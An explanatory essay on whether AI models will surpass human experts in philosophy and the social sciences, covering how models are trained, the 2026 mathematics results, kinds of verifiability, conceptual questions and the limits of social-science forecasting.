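# Whether AI models will surpass human experts in philosophy and the social sciences

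## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of human writing to produce text. Frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, now settle mathematical questions that specialists had left open for decades. It is much less clear whether they will also overtake experts in philosophy, history, economics or psychology, where answers are often disputed or take years to test.

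Two publications from the same week of October 2026 show how much these cases differ. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer had checked step by step. On 8 October, in *AI for Philosophy*, David Strohmaier (2026) wrote that there was still no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem, although he works in both AI and philosophy and is optimistic about combining them.

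Some of this contrast comes from how the two professions organise their work. Mathematicians keep lists of open problems and broadly agree on which ones matter, so outsiders can see when one is solved. Professional philosophy has no such list, as a political theorist noted on the academic blog Crooked Timber after the OpenAI release. A model could therefore do good philosophical work without anyone recording a solved problem. But record-keeping is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the way companies train their models also favours mathematics.

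### How developers train a language model

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer collects a vast amount of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually comes next in the text more probable. In symbols, pretraining lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t.

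Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and knowing some economics makes it easier to predict the next line of a paper on inflation. The model therefore learns a great deal of what people have written down. But it is trained to match whatever the author wrote. A muddled paragraph counts as much as a sound one of the same length, and the procedure does not favour a model that is right where its sources were wrong.

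The second stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model on its own answers. The developer sets a task, the model writes several attempts, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. If a model makes sixteen attempts at a problem in number theory and three end in a correct proof, the kind of reasoning in those three becomes somewhat more likely after the adjustment. Over many thousands of problems, the success rate can rise substantially. Nobody has to show the model a solution, but the procedure requires a reliable score and a model that sometimes succeeds at the outset. If all sixteen attempts fail and receive the same score, the program has no basis for favoring any of them.

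For computer code, the score can come from a unit test, a small program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the correct output. For mathematics, it can come from Lean, a programming language in which proofs are written as code. A small component of Lean, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, gives two reasons why having one computer check another's work is not circular. The kernel is conventional software with none of a language model's statistical guesswork, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

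This kind of check takes few resources and gives the same result every time, without needing an expert. As early as 2022, OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* presented a prover for Lean that had learned to solve a range of school olympiad problems. Models that did mathematics in ordinary language started from a low level. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes an OpenAI test from about five years ago on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60% and the model scored 55%. It attributes the improvement since then partly to mathematical answers being either right or wrong.

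Human grading is far more expensive, even in mathematics. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that models could soon handle the long written proofs of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, because "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." Within weeks, OpenAI claimed a gold-medal score for a general reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for the contest, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The company disclosed few details of its method. This suggests that developers can get around the shortage of human graders in mathematics, but it is unclear whether the same method would work in subjects where graders have no agreed standard.

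A question is verifiable if there is a reliable and practical way to check proposed answers, such as a proof, a test or an observed outcome. It is non-verifiable if there isn't, and many questions lie somewhere in between. Whether people have free will is a non-verifiable question. A program could confirm that an essay on free will cites real books, and perhaps that its conclusion follows from its premises once somebody has put them into symbols. It could not establish whether the premises are true, or whether the author has correctly analysed what it means to say that a person could have done otherwise. A philosopher could mark the essay, but that takes an hour or more, and a colleague on the other side of the debate might well reach the opposite verdict.

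### The mathematics results of 2026

The October release is the largest single body of evidence for what models can do when their answers can be checked. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Each family contains a main result with its consequences and alternative proofs. Most results followed one fixed procedure, which on average used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. The exceptions include a result on the Riemann zeta function whose write-up a person had edited.

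That makes fewer than one family for every ten problems. OpenAI selected what to publish, so the ratio is not a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to release the unsolved problems too, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI also says that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results.

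Techno-Science reported in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, a figure Infobae repeated on 29 November. If each family has one main result, that is roughly 150 machine-checked findings. The rest have only a written argument. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, and it revised fourteen more. Sutherland expects most of the unformalised proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reported in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his specialism and found only seven relevant and just one formally verified.

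Formal verification in Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians care about. A successful check also doesn't show that a result is new or important, and the code may not match the written proof it accompanies. This happened with OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which OpenAI published on 8 September with a Lean version, presents a proof that the equations can break down in finite time. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found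 two distinct proofs.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, said that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. OpenAI's construction uses an outside force on the fluid, which the prize rules permit. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to show a breakdown without any such force. Hindustan Times explained in *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* that outsiders cannot fully check that claim until the pair release a missing file of numerical data.

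The most firmly confirmed of the new results appeared on the same day. Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. One day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it after four checks:

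- The statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Alpöge did this work jointly with Anthropic's model Claude. By his account, he chose the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps in which he is not yet expert (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, 2026).

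OpenAI had announced three more results on 26 October. Two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of a long-standing assumption about how fast algorithms can run, are open to public scrutiny. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. On 10 November a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted a proof that the theory is mathematically well founded. The committee published the Lean formalisation after checking that it matched the problem, but the 1,147-page written proof had not appeared when Mint published *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof does not address the mass gap, which is the second half of the prize problem.

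Models have done much of the work on some important new mathematics, even if we exclude every unformalised manuscript and every unpublished proof. However, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that whatever it takes to prove the Riemann Hypothesis does not generalise much beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding.

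### The argument for surpassing, in steps

The mathematics results give some support to the case for expecting models to overtake experts in other fields, but that case can also be made without them.

1. Models come to hold what experts have written.
2. Expert knowledge leaves headroom, a distance between what experts know and what could be known from the evidence and arguments obtainable.
3. Some process takes models past the written record. It could be the combination of writings that no single person has read together, training on graded answers, or carry-over, which is improvement in one field that results from training in another.
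4. Therefore models will surpass the experts.

Premise 1 would be false if much of what experts know is never written down. An anthropologist's sense of when an informant is evading a question, or a philosopher's sense of which objection deserves a month's work, may exist mostly in practice and conversation. The premise would also be false if models learned from texts only well enough to imitate them. Such a model might be able to summarise a debate about inflation but not apply it to a new case.

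Premise 2 could fail for different reasons in different fields. In the social sciences, most of what experts cannot predict might be irreducible uncertainty, which no forecaster could predict from the information available. A model would then forecast coups only about as well as a good political scientist. In philosophy, some questions might have no true answer, or philosophers might already have set out every argument worth having.

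Premise 3 holds if any one of the three routes works, so a critic must show that all three fail. The first fails if combining texts yields only restatements of them. The second fails if training on graded answers goes wrong where no answer key exists, for instance because the graders (the people or models who assign the scores) favour essays that merely sound deep. The third fails if the skill a model acquires on proofs and programs does not transfer to other subjects.

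Someone could accept all three premises and still doubt the conclusion. The written record differs from what experts know, so a model might slightly surpass the record and still know less than the experts. The process in premise 3 also has to get far enough into the headroom described in premise 2. Experts will presumably keep advancing too, with help from the same models. Even if the conclusion is right, the premises don't establish when models would surpass experts.

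Whether anyone could tell that a model had surpassed the experts is a separate question. Infobae reported that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, described some of the October manuscripts as AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and thought it belonged in the bin. A badly written proof can still be right, and in mathematics a Lean check can correct a reader's first impression. The five physicists accepted the Yang–Mills result even though they said of the written proof, "we do not claim to fully understand" it. There is no such check for an essay on free will, so readers might dismiss one that was better than anything a philosopher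 could write, or mistake a muddled one for a breakthrough.

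## What surpassing the experts would mean, and which questions can be checked

A model's essay on free will could be better than a philosopher's in several ways. It might draw on more of the literature, or referees might think more highly of it. Its conclusion might be true where the philosopher's is false. It might contain an argument that nobody had found before and that philosophers still discuss in fifty years. A claim that models will surpass the experts can refer to any of these, so they need separate names:

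- coverage: knowing more of what people have written;
- craft: producing work that peers rate higher;
- accuracy: holding more true beliefs or making better predictions;
- discovery: finding new results that last.

It also matters which experts the model surpasses. The typical expert in economics is someone like a lecturer at an average university, and the best expert is whoever knows most about the question at hand. The field as a whole is all the experts together, and what they jointly know is the knowledge frontier. Combining the four senses with these three groups gives twelve claims.

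| | Typical expert | Best expert | Field as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Knows more of the literature than an ordinary lecturer | Knows a specialist's own literature better than the specialist | Uses texts that no living expert has read |
| Craft | Referees prefer its papers to most submissions | Referees prefer its papers to those of the leading author | Referees prefer its papers to anything the field has published |
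| Accuracy | Predicts better than most experts | Predicts better than the most accurate expert | Predicts better than the experts' pooled judgement |
| Discovery | Finds more than an average career produces | Finds more than the most productive researcher | Finds what the whole field had looked for and missed |

A model that matches the best expert already surpasses the typical one, so the claims in the first column could be true even if it is impossible to do better than the best expert. Most claims in the last column require that doing better is possible. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, ranks current models' answers below those of PhD students and professional philosophers but above those of most undergraduates. This is a personal impression of philosophical skill, and the comparison is with fairly ordinary experts. The blogger also predicts that later models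 will formulate objections and distill claims better than the best philosophers do, but will probably still not converge on the answers.

### Cases where the senses come apart

Suppose referees consistently prefer a model's papers to those of any living author, but the papers' conclusions are false. This would be a dangerous failure in medicine, but it is less clear that it would count as failure in philosophy. Kantians, who base ethics on duties, and utilitarians, who base it on total welfare, cannot both be right. At least one side has therefore defended a false theory, often with great skill, and few people would call its members bad philosophers for that reason.

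Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that an ideal Kantian would be neither better nor worse than an ideal utilitarian. If so, models could keep improving in craft without getting closer to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog replies that philosophy is presumably like biology, where someone competent enough can see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists could check that theory against fossils and living species, and it is unclear what ethicists could check their theories against.

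The opposite combination is possible too, as with the badly written but possibly correct proofs among OpenAI's October manuscripts.

Suppose a model is right about free will but persuades nobody. One correct answer is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that picked at random among three positions would be right a third of the time if one of them were true. Accuracy has to mean a good record over many questions, or at least good reasons for the answer. If the model's reasons are good, it has surpassed the philosophers who disagree with it on this question, but nobody can establish that it has. Whether it has made a discovery is harder to decide. A correct but unpublished proof can still become a recognised discovery when somebody finds and checks it, whereas an argument about free will can be recognised only if it persuades people, and people can also be persuaded of false conclusions.

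The last case is a model that does nothing except average the experts. Let *N* experts estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Write *xᵢ* for each estimate and *x̄* for their average. Then

(*x̄* − θ)² = (1/*N*) Σ(*xᵢ* − θ)² − (1/*N*) Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)².

The squared error of the experts' average estimate equals their mean squared error minus the variance of their estimates. So whenever the experts disagree, the squared error of the average is smaller than their mean squared error. The average may also be more accurate than every one of them. If three economists forecast inflation of 2%, 4% and 9%, their average forecast is 5%. If inflation turns out to be 5%, the average is exactly right, though none of the three economists is. If it turns out to be 4%, the second economist is exactly right and the average is one percentage point too high.

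A model that averages experts' forecasts could be more accurate than the best expert over a long run of forecasts. It would not have surpassed the field as a whole, because anyone with the forecasts could calculate the same average, and the model would have discovered nothing. Averaging also requires numerical answers. Averaging philosophers' confidence that utilitarianism is true would produce a level of confidence, not a new moral theory.

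### The parts of verifiability

Accuracy, and in most fields discovery, depends on getting the right answers. How well a question can be checked depends on whether it has a true answer, whether anyone can find that answer, how long a check takes and how much it costs, and whether experts agree on the method.

A question can do well on one of these and badly on another. There was an exact number of people in the city of Rome on the day Caesar died, but nobody will ever find it out. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Wei, compares how hard it is to check an answer with how hard it is to find one. A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Wei also gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli,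 which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to verify as beneficial for the general population.

Wei lists five properties that make it easier to train a model on a task:

- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- A check takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

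Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a shorter list (quoted in Willison, 2025). It must be possible to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and reward each one automatically. Both lists describe what a training program needs, which is more than a researcher needs to answer a question. An eight-month experiment can answer a psychologist's question but would be far too slow to supply the thousands of scores that training requires.

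Wei calls his first property "objective truth" but defines it as agreement. The two are different, because experts can agree on something false or disagree about something that has a definite answer. Agreement may be enough to produce a reward even when the answer is wrong.

His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His evidence is that models have solved most of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers have proposed. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from tasks that are easy to check, and it doesn't show how quickly training gets worse as checking gets harder.

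Some questions become easier to check if people prepare answers or tests in advance. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics contest and a good set of tests for a program. Psychologists could build a similar answer key from experiments they have already repeated, and historians could build one from texts whose authors they know. A model could then practise on hundreds of settled cases, though its answers to open questions would remain unchecked.

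### Conceptual questions

Many philosophical questions have no such key. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question, roughly, as one with no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but on which people can make progress by considering and debating arguments. Free will, consciousness and most of ethics qualify. The Riemann Hypothesis does not, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. The question of whether chocolate tastes better than vanilla does not qualify either, because arguments hardly help there.

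In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith uses the related term "conceptual research" for work that experiments and formal methods can't easily evaluate, and he treats philosophy as a narrower domain. For example, a historian deciding what to count as a revolution could be doing conceptual research but not philosophy.

The main thesis of Cooper and colleagues is that arguments on such questions are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially when the evaluator can see the surrounding debate, and sometimes when the evaluator considers one quality at a time. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob might object that the theory conflicts with common intuitions about cases such as the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people by sacrificing one, and that it struggles when total welfare is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that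 both objections are sensible, that the one about intuitions is more central, and that the one about infinity becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases.

Cooper and colleagues admit that the thesis is hard to justify theoretically, but they offer two kinds of evidence for it. The first is that although few large philosophical debates have ever been settled, both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. The second comes from a test on part of the dataset they built to help improve models' reasoning. Four people scored 52 critiques on scales from 0 to 1, and two others scored some of the same critiques. After seven or eight hours of meetings, the scorers had narrowed most of their large disagreements to 0.3 or less, though three remained large. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding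 opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

I expect strangers would agree less, since most of these raters had worked together on the project and they still needed long discussions to converge. Cooper and colleagues concede that other raters might have produced different results. Even complete agreement on individual arguments would not establish accuracy, because two philosophers can give every argument the same score and still disagree about where the arguments lead overall. The thesis mainly gives reason to hope that craft can be measured more reliably.

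### Six questions

The following questions come from philosophy, economics, psychology and literary history.

| Question | Does a true answer exist? | Can anyone reach it? | Time and cost | Agreed method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a set of axioms in population ethics inconsistent? | Yes | Usually, by proof | Low once the proof is in code | Yes |
| Will an experiment replicate? | Yes, given a criterion | Yes, by repeating it | Often months, plus staff and participants | Largely |
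| Did a minimum-wage rise cut employment? | Yes | Only by estimate | Months or years | In part |
| Who wrote an anonymous text? | Yes | Only if enough evidence survives | Anything from an afternoon to never | In part |
| Should one take one box in Newcomb's problem? | Disputed | No accepted way | No check available | No |
| Is utilitarianism true? | Disputed | No accepted way | No check available | No |

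Population ethics compares populations that differ in size and in how well people's lives go. One of its central problems is Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one in which everybody's life is barely worth living. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, presents a proof that no ranking of populations satisfies five conditions, which are roughly these:

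- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Having enough excellent lives in place of barely good ones makes up for a slight loss to one other person.
- Lifting enough worse-off people to just below the level of one better-off person makes up for lowering that person slightly to the same level.
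- There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of good lives instead is at least as good.
- There is some number of excellent lives, and some number of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good lives.

Arrhenius assumes that some ranking satisfies all five conditions and derives a contradiction. He does this by repeating the small trade-offs in the second and third until they connect very good lives with very bad ones.

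This repetition assumes that a finite chain of slight differences connects any two levels of welfare, as Thornley explains in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*. Later philosophers challenged that assumption. Suppose instead that we compare lives by their amount *h* of higher goods, such as love and autonomy, and use their amount *l* of lower goods, such as mild pleasure, only to break ties. If a slight difference changes only *l*, no number of slight steps leads from a life with love in it to one without. A ranking that adds up *h* and *l* across each population and compares the totals in the same way satisfies all five conditions. Thornley restores the impossibility result with new conditions about slight increases in risk. He also notes that the proof needs a slightly stronger version of the fifth condition than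 Arrhenius had published.

A computer check would probably have exposed the faulty wording and made the assumption explicit. Something similar happened with Arrow's theorem, a basic result in economics and political science. It states that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports that when Tobias Nipkow used a proof checker on published proofs of the theorem, he found no errors in one, but two omissions in the central lemma of another prevented him from formalising it. Such a check cannot establish that the conditions are reasonable in either field.

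Psychologists can find out whether an experiment will replicate by running it again. They first have to decide what counts as success, such as an effect in the same direction that is unlikely to be due to chance. One repetition can mislead, because even a large study may have a one-in-ten chance of missing a real effect. Several repetitions give a firmer answer, but they don't establish the theory behind the experiment. If a flaw in the original design produces the effect, an exact copy may reproduce it even though the theory is false.

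The minimum-wage question has a true answer that nobody can observe. A state's restaurants might employ 100,000 people before a rise and 101,000 a year later. The rise eliminated 2,000 jobs if they would otherwise have employed 103,000, but created 500 if they would have employed 100,500. An economist has to estimate what employment would have been without the rise, perhaps from a neighbouring state that left its minimum wage alone. Two economists with the same data can choose different neighbours and reach opposite conclusions, and waiting another year does not reveal what would have happened.

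The question of who wrote an anonymous pamphlet has a correct answer, but too little evidence may survive to find it. A letter in an archive could settle the question quickly. Without one, a scholar can compare the pamphlet's vocabulary and style with those of likely authors, and can test this method on texts whose authors are known. A method that is right 95% of the time on such texts deserves some trust, but it could still fail on the pamphlet, for example if the real author is not among the candidates.

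You don't need evidence of this kind to work on Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. If its predictions are right with probability *p*, taking only the closed box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both has (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking only the closed box therefore has the higher expected value whenever *p* is above 0.5005. The opposing argument is that your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so taking both always leaves you $1,000 richer than taking one.

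Bentham's Bulldog observes that nobody needs a physical experiment to answer Newcomb's problem, and an experiment wouldn't help much anyway. People who take one box would go home with more money on average, but defenders of taking both already accept that and deny that it makes taking one box rational. The problem also shows a limit to the thesis that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues note that if an argument rests entirely on the claim that one ought to take one box, and a critic rejects that claim, a rater has to take a side on the original question.

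Whether utilitarianism is true is at least as hard to check, but proofs still bear on it. Arrhenius points out that total utilitarianism violates the fifth condition on his list, because enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of suffering. A utilitarian therefore has to reject that condition. Nobody can prove that this is a mistake, and there may be no fact about whether it is. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to questions such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, though people may still care a great deal about the answer. If he is right, a model could surpass philosophers on such questions in craft, or by reaching conclusions that people would endorse after reflection, but not in accuracy as defined here.

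Philosophy thus includes both the easiest and the hardest questions in the table to check. Strohmaier considers decision theory, axiomatic metaphysics and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief) among the most promising areas for AI because they allow verification. This is plausible for their theorems, but decision theory also includes Newcomb's problem, which is much harder to check. A question's field is therefore a poor guide to whether a model could learn to answer it.

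The social sciences are just as mixed. In voting theory, a proof can settle whether a set of axioms is inconsistent, but Cooper and colleagues treat which properties a voting rule should have as a conceptual question. A single study of the minimum wage might contain a theorem about how employers set pay, an estimate of the jobs lost, and a judgement about whether higher wages for some workers justify that loss.

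## How much social scientists know and how much can be known

Social scientists often make poor predictions, even on questions that have true answers. It is tempting to infer that a better predictor would do much better. Whether that follows depends on what holds the experts back, and there are three limits to keep apart:

- The expert ceiling is the best accuracy that social scientists now achieve.
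- The data ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the data that already exist.
- The chance ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with every fact that somebody could have collected before the event. Irreducible uncertainty is whatever lies above it.

A better analyst could get from the expert ceiling to the data ceiling using only existing data. Getting from there to the chance ceiling requires new surveys, experiments or records. Headroom includes both gaps, but a model that only reads and reasons can narrow only the first.

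### Forecasts of politics, society and experiments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known test of expert forecasting in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in the mid-1980s, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts of world events from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's government debt rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert gave each a probability. On average the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and they were hardly any better inside their specialism than outside it. Simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat the experts, and more elaborate statistical models did so by a wider margin.

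Those statistical models used past figures that the experts could have looked up. The experts were therefore below the data ceiling, and anyone who made better use of public data could have surpassed them.

Later tournaments support this. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, had competing teams estimate probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether a leader would leave office by a given date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers for their team, the Good Judgment Project. Each year they grouped the most accurate 2% as "superforecasters". Most were not specialists in the subjects they forecast, yet they largely kept their lead in later years, which luck alone would not explain. About an hour of training also made ordinary volunteers roughly 10% more accurate.

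Most of the tournament questions resolved within about a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. This may be because more unforeseeable events intervene over longer periods, which lowers the highest accuracy anyone could achieve, or because nobody has a good theory of slow political change. The forecasts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

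The same difficulty arises with forecasts of social trends. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (2023), Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues gave social scientists historical data on life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and other topics, and asked for monthly forecasts for the following year. They ran two tournaments, with 86 teams in the first and 120 in the second. On average the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

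One of those simple models was a random walk, which assumes that next month's figure will be this month's figure plus an unpredictable change. If polarisation behaves like that, the best possible forecast is this month's figure, and even a social scientist who understood polarisation perfectly would only tie with the baseline. A tie could therefore mean that social scientists know nothing about polarisation or that they already predict it as well as possible. However, Grossmann and colleagues also found that scientists did better if they had expertise in the domain, used simpler models and based their predictions on prior data. At least some of the others could probably have made more accurate predictions with the data available.

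Social scientists look much better at predicting the average behaviour of a group in an experiment. In a test that the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope reported in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), nearly 10,000 people scored points by pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes under different incentives. Some earned money for every hundred points, some raised money for charity, and some only heard how well others had done. After seeing the results for three versions of the task, 208 academics forecast the average score in fifteen more. The mean of their forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics, which is the averaging effect described in the previous section. Seniority and citations made no difference to accuracy. Non-experts made larger errors but ranked the versions just as well.

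Several hundred people took part in each version, so chance accounts for little of the remaining error. A forecaster who understood motivation better could have beaten the academics' average. Chance matters more in a forecast of one person's life, because it can't average out across many people.

### Predicting individual lives

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe the largest test of that kind, the Fragile Families Challenge, in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a study that has followed several thousand American children, most with unmarried parents, since their birth around 2000. The organisers gave researchers from the social sciences and data science 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's first nine years. For half the families they also released six outcomes at age fifteen, including the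 child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The researchers had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results the organisers had held back, and 160 teams made valid submissions.

The organisers scored them by

R² = 1 − Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² / Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²,

where *yᵢ* is the outcome for family *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average outcome among the families used for training. A team that predicts the average for everyone scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades, and the other four did not exceed 0.06, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025). Salganik and colleagues compared them with a benchmark that used only four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome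 or something close to it. The best submissions were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many were worse.

By then researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using the same study. Salganik and colleagues suggest several ways to reconcile this research with the poor predictions. One is that social scientists understand child development much less than they believed. Another is that prediction is the wrong test, since a sociologist can accurately describe the wealth gap between Black and white Americans without being able to predict anyone's wealth. The second explanation has some merit, but it concerns other kinds of knowledge and doesn't settle how much better anyone could have predicted the six outcomes.

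Most outcomes in the study are hard to predict, not just these six. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 statistical models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected procedure did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were far more predictable, such as household income (0.53) and the teenager's height (0.62). But for height, a model with only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did almost as well as the full procedure. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and did not test newer ones already trained on many other tables of data.

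### Splitting the error

How much better could a predictor do with the same data? Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, approach this with a standard result from statistics. Let *X* be everything the data contain about a child, *Y* the child's grades at fifteen and *f̂*(*X*) the prediction. Then

E[(*Y* − *f̂*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f̂*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²].

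The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right measures how much grades vary among children with identical records. Any method must make the same prediction for all of these children, so no method can remove this term. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, but it is irreducible only with this dataset, so it determines the data ceiling, not the chance ceiling. The second term, learning error, measures how far the prediction is from the true average grade for children with that record. A better analyst could reduce it to zero.

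Now take the best R² for grades, 0.19, and measure error as a share of the total variance in grades. The best team's error was 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. If the data ceiling is an R² of *c*, then

0.81 = (1 − *c*) + (*c* − 0.19),

where the first bracket is the irreducible error and the second is the learning error. The following table gives the result for four possible values of *c*. The last column shows how much a perfect analyst could reduce the typical error, meaning the square root of the average squared error.

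| Data ceiling (*c*) | Irreducible error | Learning error | Largest possible cut in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 7% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 21% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.81 | 100% |

If grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the four-point scale, the best team's typical error is about 0.63 points. If the data allow an R² of at most 0.30, a perfect analyst would reduce that error to about 0.59 points. R² would rise by more than half, but a parent or teacher would hardly notice the 0.04-point improvement.

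The Challenge does not show which row is correct. The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. This would be expected if they had all come close to the data ceiling, but also if the small sample had held them all back. Each team had only 2,121 families from which to learn the role of thousands of variables. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only linear effects and interactions between pairs, there would be 500,500 quantities to estimate.

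Learning error can fall if the data include many more families or if the analyst brings in outside knowledge. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that experts currently have knowledge that would identify a few decisive variables. If they are right, a language model could not get that knowledge from experts' writing, however much sociology and psychology it has read, and would have to work it out itself.

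### What the data left out

The irreducible error of one dataset can itself be divided. Let *Z* be the relevant facts that somebody could have recorded by the child's ninth birthday but nobody did. By the law of total variance,

E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*, *Z*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *X*, *Z*] | *X*)].

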